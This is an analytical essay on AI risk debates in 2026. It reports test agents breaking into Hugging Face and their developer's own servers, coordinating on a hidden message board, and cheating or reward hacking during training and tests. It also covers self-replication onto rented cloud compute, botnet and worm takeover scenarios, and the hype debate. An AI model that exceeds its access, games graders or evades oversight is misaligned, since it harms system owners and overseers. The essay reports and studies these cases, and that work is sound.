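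When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one of them assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Others turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July, eleven days after the message board appeared, and began stopping the test runs. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the limited sense that it didn't know what they were doing, but it could still switch them off once it found out.

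Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, objects to calling such agents "rogue" because he considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. He is right that it suggests a rebellion, whereas these agents were trying much too hard to pass a test. It also distracts from decisions people made, such as giving agents impossible tasks with no acceptable way to give up. But the conduct is just as worrying without the word, and Moody's article also reports growing concern among researchers.

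### Cheating in training and in tests

An accident is a poor experiment because nobody chose the conditions in advance and there may be nothing to compare it with. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly made up for this by reviewing their training records and running further tests.

OpenAI studied its agents' written reasoning and found that they probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs behind the research model. In OpenAI's example, an agent had to change the time on a social media post, but its tools couldn't do it. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such rewards can teach a model to look for a workaround whenever a task seems impossible.

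OpenAI allowed its ExploitGym agents different amounts of reasoning, and those allowed more were also more likely to end up on the message board. This is closer to an experiment, because the company set the limits itself. But it doesn't show that working longer changes a model's aims, since an agent with more time also has more opportunity to come across a message board.

The security start-up Gray Swan measured how often current models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) compares agents across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

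Both companies investigated their own products and measured different faults, so their results don't show whose models behave better. Anthropic's tests before release had also failed to reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

Even a low rate of cheating can produce many cases. If 1% of a company's 10,000 agents cheated, there would be 100. Agents that can communicate are more dangerous, because one that finds a way to cheat can share it with all the others, as happened in July.

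Even a careful test can make a model look safer than it is. The model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and a scorer may miss subtle cheating. Such cheating could become harder to detect. Nolan reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluations, the Astra model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

### From cheating to extinction

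Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They say explicitly that this is not hyperbole. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has roughly four steps:

1. Developers don't write a model's aims. They reward results, and the aims that emerge may match what the developers wanted only under the conditions of training. Evolution favoured people who had children, for example, and those people went on to invent contraception.
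2. A superintelligence with almost any aim would find energy, materials and computing power useful, and would have reason to remove anybody who might switch it off. It would not need to hate people.
3. People would lose the resulting conflict.
4. There would be no second attempt, because developers can't fully test how a system behaves when it is able to win until it actually is able to win.

A weak form of the first step has good support. OpenAI wanted its models to learn to do tasks as intended, but it rewarded some that had cheated and got more cheating. Training also produced some of the behavior OpenAI wanted, such as an agent's refusal to attack Hugging Face. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate of harmful conduct was about 80% for Mythos 5 and about 30% for the newer models, which suggests that developers can reduce it. But that falls far short of what Yudkowsky and Soares consider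 enough, because they think one failure by a superintelligence would be fatal.

The evidence for the second step is thinner. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the break-in a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. It distinguishes between succeeding at the task at hand, repeating the kinds of action that worked before, and gaining capabilities that make success more likely in general. An AI that did the third would begin to resemble the system Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The agents did collect access on the chance that it would be useful. But passing a test is a modest aim, and there is no evidence that they would have kept taking over servers after passing. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a far more capable system might secure its score by taking control of everyone able to change that score. This is coherent, but the incidents don't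 show that it is likely.

We can learn even less about the third step from the break-in. The agents got in each other's way, made confident predictions that proved wrong, and looked for a general way to fool the grader but never found one. A superintelligence would by definition be much better at all of this, so their clumsiness doesn't refute the argument. But taking over some of a start-up's servers is very different from defeating humanity, so their successes don't prove the argument either.

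The fourth step is probably the most important point of disagreement. Engineers make most technologies safe by learning from failures, and the failures of summer 2026 taught companies a lot without killing anybody. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, companies may get many more such lessons. Yudkowsky and Soares think lessons from systems too weak to win may not apply to one that is strong enough. Anthropic's simulations are a small example of this difficulty, because the newer models might behave differently in a situation they believed was real.

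Even incidents that developers could learn from are easy to miss. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an early version had broken into real systems during a test in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August. The lack of known incidents was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, although METR's conclusion may well have been correct, since the January incident was nowhere near a catastrophe.

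### "That sounds like science fiction"

Carlini mostly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which says that a machine better than people at everything would kill everyone. He agrees that such a machine might pose an existential threat. He thinks there are reasonable arguments against the book, but his essay doesn't set them out. He is more interested in a bad argument he often hears, that the idea sounds like science fiction.

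He replies that today's language models would have sounded like science fiction five or ten years ago. He also mentions an old article that argued nuclear weapons were impossible, published not long before somebody built one. These examples show that a strange idea can come true, but not that this one will. Science fiction has included submarines, which exist, and time machines, which don't, so an idea's resemblance to fiction isn't evidence in either direction.

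A better, related objection is that a detailed story can feel convincing even though every added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance. This is a good reason to doubt any particular account of how the world ends, including the one in *AI 2027*.

This objection is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they believe that many different routes lead to the same result, just as there are many ways to lose to Stockfish at chess. A critic therefore has to find a step that all the routes share and explain why it would fail. One possibility is that models never become capable enough. Another is that developers learn to give them the intended aims, and evidence for this is at least possible. A steady fall in cheating as models improved would count, provided that the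 models couldn't tell the tests from real work.

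## Could AI agents take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a warning about AI that included both a date and a measure of the harm. Most such warnings don't, so nobody can say afterwards whether they were right. His is worth reading closely because some of the people who repeated or attacked it were discussing a slightly different claim.

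### What Amodei forecast

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. One is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly, he thinks, because models now help build their successors. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. He writes that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to do this by "taking over the entire internet" with a botnet that is hard to remove. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if models become more powerful without guardrails.

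Amodei's forecast is about what a swarm could do if it were more capable than July's and about as badly behaved, and he gives no probability. The period he named, six to twelve months after the essay, runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, so it had not begun in early December 2026. News reports changed some of these details. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, wrote "within half a year", which is only the near end of the range. Ortutay gave the damage as "billions of dollars", about a hundredth of Amodei's figure.

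A claim about capability is hard to check. If nothing has happened by September 2027, Amodei could still maintain that a swarm would have been able to do it. "Taking over" is also vague. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, says the more useful question is what the phrase means operationally. Agents could not control every connected device, if only because the internet is made up of so many separate networks and technologies. A more reasonable reading is that they would control so many machines, or such important ones, that people could not rely on the internet for ordinary business until somebody removed the agents. That is still an extreme forecast, but we can examine it.

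### Ordinary botnets

A botnet is a group of infected devices that someone controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer of the forecast, gives a recent example. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department, together with German and Canadian authorities, moved against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators had rented the devices out to other criminals. One camera can do little, but if several hundred thousand devices send traffic to the same website at once, real visitors can't get through.

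None of this requires AI. In 2016 a program called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day, and over 600,000 at its peak that November. It got in by trying about sixty default usernames and passwords that owners had never changed.

Common estimates put the number of connected devices today at around 20 billion, so the four botnets of March had infected about one in 7,000. To go from there to anything like a takeover, a swarm would have to do five things:

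1. Get into many different kinds of system.
2. Spread faster than the owners can respond.
3. Stay in place after people discover it.
4. Coordinate its work without human direction.
5. Find enough computing power that nobody is about to switch off.

### Getting in and spreading

By September, models had already shown considerable skill at breaking into computer systems. Claude Mythos Preview had found zero-days in every major operating system and browser, and OpenAI's agents had run their own code on a real company's servers. Finding a flaw in each kind of system is still much easier than controlling all the organisations that use those systems.

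Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". Brenner (2026) summarises his reasons in *AI Security Risks*. Martin thinks Amodei assumes that three decades of defences would be missing or would all fail. These include network segmentation (dividing a network so an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest), monitoring, security software on each machine, protection against floods of traffic, teams that respond to break-ins, and joint operations against botnets. Martin saw no credible explanation of how one swarm could capture and keep so many kinds of equipment and software.

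As an invented example, suppose an attack has to get past six defences, each of which independently stops it half the time. It would then succeed against one organisation in 64. Martin would be right that the swarm fails almost everywhere, but if it tried ten million organisations, it would get into about 156,000 of them. His argument is therefore very strong against a takeover of the "entire" internet but weaker against a botnet bigger than any so far.

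The defences may also fail together more often than this calculation assumes, because many organisations buy them from the same few companies. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Public libraries of code are another shared weakness, and Claude Mythos 5 reached real systems through one during a test. According to 字母榜, an investigation published the day before Amodei's essay blamed OpenAI's agents for an attack in May on another such library, RubyGems, though RubyGems had not confirmed this.

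One example of spreading is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, which researchers at the security company Calif built with help from AI models. It attacked WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users. According to Sabin, it could hijack an account, read private messages and pass itself on to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. This is the most worrying demonstration so far of any of the five steps, because a malicious version might have spread very widely. But people directed the work, the worm worked in only one app, and controlling someone's WeChat account gives an attacker much less power than controlling their phone.

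A traditional worm repeats the same attack until it runs out of machines with the same flaw. An agent could in principle examine each new system and devise an attack that suits it, moving from a phone to an office network and from there to a water company's pumps. The agents in July improvised in roughly this way, but mostly against one company.

### Staying in place and working together

Botnets of cameras can last for years because people rarely check the cameras. Mirai, one such botnet, was not well hidden. Its malware existed only in a device's memory, so restarting a camera removed it until another infected device logged in with the same password. Authorities usually try to stop a botnet by targeting the servers that send it commands.

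AI could make botnets harder to shut down. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who ran a live botnet with the help of Google's Gemini. He told the model in plain Russian what he wanted, and it moved the botnet to a new command server in six minutes. Trend Micro's researchers worked out from more than 200 session logs that he did just 11% of the work himself. Police in three countries can't arrange a joint operation that quickly, but they can prepare in secret and seize all the servers at once. Moving quickly also doesn't help the criminal if the infected devices can't find the new address.

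The Hugging Face break-in provides little evidence that AI agents can persist, since the company shut them out. Martin complains in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that Amodei doesn't explain how the botnet would survive or escape law enforcement.

The evidence on coordination is better. Roughly 700 agents coordinated the July attack with no person directing them. But they used a message board that OpenAI had not yet noticed, and a defender who finds such a board can read it or cut it off. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, points out that a swarm does not have to be perfect. He thinks thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. That seems right, but keeping control of a botnet for months is harder than causing disruption, because one careless agent can expose the rest.

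### Where the models would run

After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Johnson contrasts this with the view of Matt Tait, who used to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and sees "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models escaping in this way, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who studies how to control models, is also sceptical. He told Ortutay that he would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems.

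Rough figures mostly support Tait and Thickstun. The leading companies don't publish the size of their models, but a model made up of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A top graphics card for a home computer has about 32, and a security camera has less than one, so no botnet of cameras could run such a model. But a single server with eight recent AI chips has more than 1,000 gigabytes, and cloud companies rent out such servers worldwide. Copying the model to one would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. "Zero chance" is therefore too strong, although an escaping model would first have to reach its own files, which developers guard, and then go unnoticed on somebody else's expensive equipment.

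Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks it might manage the last part. In his scenario, a system rents computing power from a cloud company, or uses it without the owner's knowledge, and supports itself by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin. "They can't unplug you," he told Ortutay. Criminals already hijack companies' cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. The victim may not find out until the bill arrives, but the bill makes this kind of theft hard to hide indefinitely.

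A botnet does not need a capable model on every device, so the argument about copying only partly applies. The cameras could run simple malware and receive commands from models in a few data centres. This would avoid the shortage of suitable hardware, but anyone who cut off the models would leave the devices with only the last commands they received. In July, OpenAI could stop the swarm by stopping the test runs because the models had stayed on its own computers.

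Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls the need for computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If attackers use a commercial model, the company that runs it can watch them and cut them off. If they use one that anybody can download, they have to pay for the computing, whereas a botnet of hijacked cameras costs almost nothing. If an agent needed $20 of computing to break into each reasonably well-defended machine, breaking into a million would cost $20 million, which a large criminal group might be able to afford, and a billion would cost $20 billion.

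A way to stop AI agents is useful only if someone uses it in time. OpenAI took eleven days to notice the activity in July, and a fast worm can do a great deal of damage in a day.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

No one has ever taken over the internet, so there is no direct base rate for a takeover. The closest substitute is the record of destructive worms, which Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They think the two most expensive cyberattacks ever were probably WannaCry, which they estimate cost about $1 billion, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion. Both happened in 2017 and used tools that America's National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published that April.

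In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted people's files, demanded a ransom, and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Before encrypting anything, the program tried to contact a meaningless web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it. This accidental "kill switch" halted the attack after seven hours.

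NotPetya followed in June, hidden in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The attackers designed it to damage only Ukraine, but it spread to the networks of foreign companies that did business there.

Halstead and Righetti then consider worse versions of both attacks. With modest changes to the code, WannaCry would have had no kill switch and NotPetya would not have been limited to one country. They estimate that the worst case could plausibly have cost on the order of $100 billion, ten times as much as NotPetya, but they ask readers to treat their figures as order-of-magnitude guides.

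Halstead and Righetti also explain why such worms are rare. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Security has improved since then, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. A worm of this kind now needs what they call an elite exploit, which has to spread without any action by the user, let the attacker run programs remotely with high privileges, and work against widely used software. Writing one is much harder than the rest of the work. The 2017 leak was a sort of natural experiment, because both worms appeared within weeks of the exploits becoming public.

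The question for 2026 is whether models can supply elite exploits. The eight Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built from security updates are not elite, because each required the attacker to already have some access. The WeChat worm needed no action by the user and attacked very popular software, but it took over accounts rather than devices. Halstead and Righetti did not investigate Mythos in depth, but they find it difficult to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would make elite exploits available to many more people.

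Halstead and Righetti defined a threshold at which a model's help would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed security experts and forecasters with good track records, with 17 to 21 people in each round. Respondents compared a world in which AI had stopped improving with one in which anybody could download a model that met the threshold. In the second world, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion in damage during 2026 was about three times as high. Their median estimate of total yearly damage was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. The median expert expected models to meet the threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both estimates predate Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider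 them conservative.

Past worms give a crude estimate of the probabilities. If NotPetya is the only worm since 1998 to have cost $10 billion, such worms occur about once in 28 years, or a chance of roughly 3.5% a year. Tripling that gives about 11% a year, or 5% for the six months between March and September 2027. A $100 billion worm must be less likely still, since there hasn't been one. These probabilities are alarming for a six-month period, but far too low to predict that such a worm will appear.

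The base rate also comes entirely from worms that people released, mostly on purpose, whereas Amodei describes a swarm that would act without anybody wanting it to. The only record of that is a handful of incidents from 2026, none of which did damage on anything like this scale.

### Damage without a takeover

The damage could happen without the takeover, although Amodei connects the two. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 49,000 computers and servers and estimated its losses at up to $300 million, or roughly $6,000 per machine. At that rate, an attacker would have to ruin about 16 million machines to do $100 billion of damage. That is fewer than 2% of the more than one billion computers that run Windows.

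A purely destructive attack needs only the first two steps on the list, getting in and spreading. It doesn't have to survive discovery, because by then the data are already gone. It needs no coordination and hardly any computing power once somebody has written the worm. It can therefore do without the steps that have the weakest evidence.

An accident in 2024 showed that crashing a small share of machines can cause widespread disruption. Ortutay recalls that a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The losses came to billions of dollars, but far less than $6,000 per machine. The computers' data were intact, and engineers quickly worked out a repair. To cause $100 billion in losses, an attack would probably have to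 destroy data that victims could not easily restore, on machines that other businesses depended on.

Amodei's damage estimate is easier to defend than his claim about a takeover. His figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is a few times the worst case in the worm report, and estimates this rough could easily be wrong by that much. There is much less evidence for his claim about a persistent botnet covering the whole internet, and most of his critics focused on that. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. This criticism is fair, because Amodei's essay has only one sentence on the botnet and doesn't explain how it would work.

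Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a vice president at the security company SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI council on frontier risk, calls it "magical thinking" to say that AI will be able to hack everything, can therefore control everything, and will therefore kill us all (quoted in Johnson). Each of these inferences does need its own argument. For example, an intruder in a hospital's payroll system does not control its ventilators. But AI could still hack many hospitals without being able to control everything, and Guerrero-Saade agrees that the summer's incidents deserve to be taken seriously.

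Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, complains that people are arguing about doom when they should be improving defences, for example by monitoring agents, restricting what they may do and detecting unusual behaviour. He admits that these controls would sacrifice some capability and speed. They would make both a takeover and a destructive worm less likely, so a company does not have to settle the dispute before adopting them.

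Brenner worries that the exaggeration gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the larger warning. It was also unnecessary, because the first step of Amodei's plan is worthwhile whether or not a botnet could seize the internet. In that step, each leading company would give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, and Anthropic has committed to this. Such evaluators might have recognised the agents' notes to one another in May, before any break-ins.

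In a post about her "beloved cybersnarkosphere", Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, replied to people who mocked the forecast. Brenner recommends her post and an article by the security writer Daniel Miessler about a slow path to AI takeover. Martin's objections have less force against a slow path. Companies are already giving agents passwords, budgets and permission to install software, because this saves work. An agent with this access doesn't have to break through a company's defences, and its actions may not trigger monitoring alerts. If most large organisations came to depend on agents built on the same few models, a fault in one model could affect a large part of the economy without any elite exploit. But this would probably take years, which would leave time to notice the dependence and reduce it, and it would not support a forecast for 2027.

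### The forecast in December 2026

Twelve weeks after the essay, the two conditions in Amodei's forecast were moving in different directions. Models had become more capable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gets full marks on a test of writing exploits. Misalignment is harder to measure, but the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in fewer than 5% of runs in Gray Swan's December tests. If that reflects how they behave elsewhere, a swarm of those companies' models "with a similar level of misalignment" is becoming less likely. The tests are less reassuring about the industry as a whole, because two other models cheated in more than half of their runs.

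The autumn's attacks with ARTEX, the free hacking tool, are somewhat relevant to persistence, because the tool kept spreading after its developer withdrew it. But many separate attackers were using copies of it, and people were still in charge of the campaigns that the FBI described on 5 December. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether agents could run a botnet for their own purposes.

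Amodei published a second part of his essay on 30 November. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project quotes him as still considering a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and as believing that it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible. Amodei's position would be strange if he thought a takeover of the internet was likely by the following September. It makes more sense if he regards the botnet as an unlikely disaster that is bad enough to plan for, but it would have helped if he had given a probability.

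Two kinds of evidence before September 2027 would make the forecast considerably more credible. One would be a botnet that survived a coordinated police operation because models kept rebuilding it without human help. The other would be an agent that obtained its own computing power outside its developer's control and kept it for weeks. A worm that caused very expensive damage would not be enough, because people released two such worms in 2017 without help from a language model.

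## Is the concern hype or a distraction?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his warning in September. As Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the company was also boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Many critics therefore asked what Amodei stood to gain before they asked whether he was right. Others care less about motives and think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting, or that exaggerated warnings will teach the public to ignore sound ones.

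### Danger as a sales pitch

AI companies have to persuade investors to pay for very expensive computing before anyone knows whether customers will cover the cost. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that warnings of extinction help with this, "intentional or not". He writes that a technology that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Researchers and executives gave a similar warning in an open letter in March 2023, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

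Amodei is an obvious target for this criticism. Earlier in 2026 he published a 19,000-word essay saying that "humanity needs to wake up", while Anthropic was trying to raise money at a valuation of $350 billion. In *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, Tangermann concluded that Amodei had "an enormous financial interest in positioning himself as the solution".

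Warnings may also lead to rules that suit the companies. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for her work on the industry's harms and hype, makes this case in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She says executives market unreliable systems as "superintelligent" and lobby to regulate themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

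Even a strict rule can favour a large company. Suppose a law made every developer spend $20 million a year on safety tests. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The larger company might welcome the law even if the tests were useless. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei wants the government to require the testing that Anthropic already does.

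This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but it is a weak argument against regulation, because legislators could exempt small developers and a rule that helps Anthropic may still help everyone else. Karpf and Gebru both want more outside control of the companies than Amodei proposes, so their criticism doesn't support the view that AI needs no special attention.

The more careful critics accept that the people raising concerns are sincere. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that the Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September meant what they said. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Karpf also believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

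Near the start of his November 2025 essay, Carlini tells readers that he works for Anthropic, that he would gain financially if language models succeeded, and that this should affect how they read him. He believes he would quit if he thought the harms outweighed the benefits. The disclosure is helpful, but he still has a financial interest, and people often overestimate what they would give up for a principle.

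### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that he left two months before it would have vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

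The Kokotajlo case comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the fullest reply to the commercial objection. Alexander also shows that people outside the companies are worried. In 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time.

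Amodei was discussing the risks of superintelligence before Anthropic existed, so he did not take up the subject to promote the company. Alexander found a 62-page record of a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed these risks with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI didn't exist then either, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry.

Alexander calls the cynical stories "clearly false". He refutes the claim that executives invented the danger to raise their share price, but Serazio and Seymour argue something different, that a sincere warning can work as advertising. The 2013 debate also shows that Amodei was worried about superintelligence before there were capable language models to study. A critic could fairly reply that Amodei has interpreted the evidence of 2026 to fit a conviction he already held.

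A week before he discussed Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026) pressed this point in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He writes that the Anthropic researchers believe what they say, but that this is no reason for other people to believe them. He describes them as ideologues from one small community, and expects Coxon to find another well-paid job quickly. His language is harsh, but he is right that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are not independent witnesses, since they worked at the same company and may have learned to worry from the same people. The survey is a better answer to Karpf because it reached many researchers outside that community, although it still measures only what researchers believe.

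The stock market's reaction is another hint. On 14 September, the first day of trading after several AI executives called for a slowdown, the Nasdaq index fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia fell more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating the companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that might profit by cutting it. A call for a slowdown therefore costs some technology companies money and saves others money. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so the day's prices don't directly show how the call affected them.

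The companies' advertising doesn't dwell on danger. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Some commercials show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. Perhaps danger impresses investors and puts off customers, but OpenAI also said nothing publicly about its agents' posts on a German wiki until outsiders found them, which would be strange if it thought misbehaving agents were good publicity.

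### What a motive can show

A motive is relevant because it affects how likely someone would be to give a warning if there were no danger. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. An executive who profits from alarm might warn of it 90% of the time if it is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, so that warning should raise your estimate only to about 14%. A researcher who loses money by speaking might warn of it 50% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, so that warning should raise your estimate to about 53%.

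Karpf would object to the 5%, with some justification. Giving up equity rules out the possibility that a researcher is lying for money, but one who is sincerely mistaken would give the warning anyway. If the 5% were really 40%, the researcher's sacrifice would raise your estimate to only 12%.

The same rule limits what a critic can prove. If executives would warn about extinction whether or not the danger was real, their warnings aren't evidence either way, and your estimate stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if they were more likely to warn when there was no danger. Showing that Amodei has a motive is a reason to set aside his opinion and look at other evidence, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company has also acknowledged.

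Seymour also disputes the claim itself. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that extinction theories mistake a regularity in its output for a real cause. He may be right about the model's inner life, but the chess program Stockfish wins games without having goals in that sense.

When outsiders can't check a company's data, its motives are good evidence of how far to trust its claims. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully test its judgements that Claude Mythos 5.1 might help somebody make a weapon and that the remaining risk is low. The company could benefit from both, since the first makes the product sound powerful and the second makes it sound safe. An embarrassing admission deserves more trust. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic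 had no plan yet for the problem, an admission that seems unlikely to help the company sell shares.

Outside evaluators could make it possible to check more of the data, but Karpf doubts that the ones Amodei proposes would stay independent. They would have desks at Anthropic, where Karpf has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. He expects that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and that the money to pay them as much would come from people invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have government authority. Karpf's objection would be much weaker if a public body chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on the whole industry.

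Anyone who discounts warnings because the people giving them have a financial interest should discount reassurances for the same reason. Alexander points out that LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Many of the experts who recommend better security practices work for companies that sell security. These financial interests do not make LeCun or the security experts wrong.

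### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Carlini spends much of his essay on people AI is already hurting. In 2025 two parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself, and seven similar lawsuits followed that November. Data centres have also pushed up electricity prices for some of their neighbours. Carlini explains that power is probably less than a tenth of the cost of a data centre, so its owners can afford to pay twice the usual rate, and households have to compete with them.

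Some critics think warnings about extinction make current harms easier to neglect. In a passage quoted by Carlini, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that people in AI safety begin from "concern about fake scenarios", while those who work on current harms begin from civil and human rights. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, warned in their book *AI Snake Oil* against letting "the bugbear of existential risk" distract people from more immediate harms. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering".

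*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, September 2026) directs the objection more specifically at tech executives. Lennard finds the timing of their warnings suspicious, because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. She thinks talk of a distant apocalypse is convenient for the executives even if they are sincere, so their beliefs hardly matter.

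Carlini, who recalls spending about three hours with Kapoor and Kokotajlo in the autumn of 2025, says that Kapoor has since publicly regretted the passage and wished he hadn't used the word "detract". This concession is about whether one concern takes attention from the other, and it doesn't mean that Kapoor now expects a catastrophe.

Carlini rejects the objection for three reasons. He wants to recruit from capability research, not from work on present harms. He also says that researchers are not interchangeable, since someone good at detecting bias in hiring software may be no good at stopping jailbreaks. And he thinks that, for now, most safety work helps with both present and long-term harms.

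The first two replies are convincing about researchers. They are less convincing about money, because a foundation can give the same dollar to either cause, and about politics, because a parliamentary committee has limited time. Whether the third reply holds depends on the measure. Independent testing, incident reports and legal liability would help with both kinds of harm. Other measures address only one, such as filters that block questions about viruses, which could help prevent a pandemic, or audits of tenant screening, which could help tenants whom a model has wrongly rejected.

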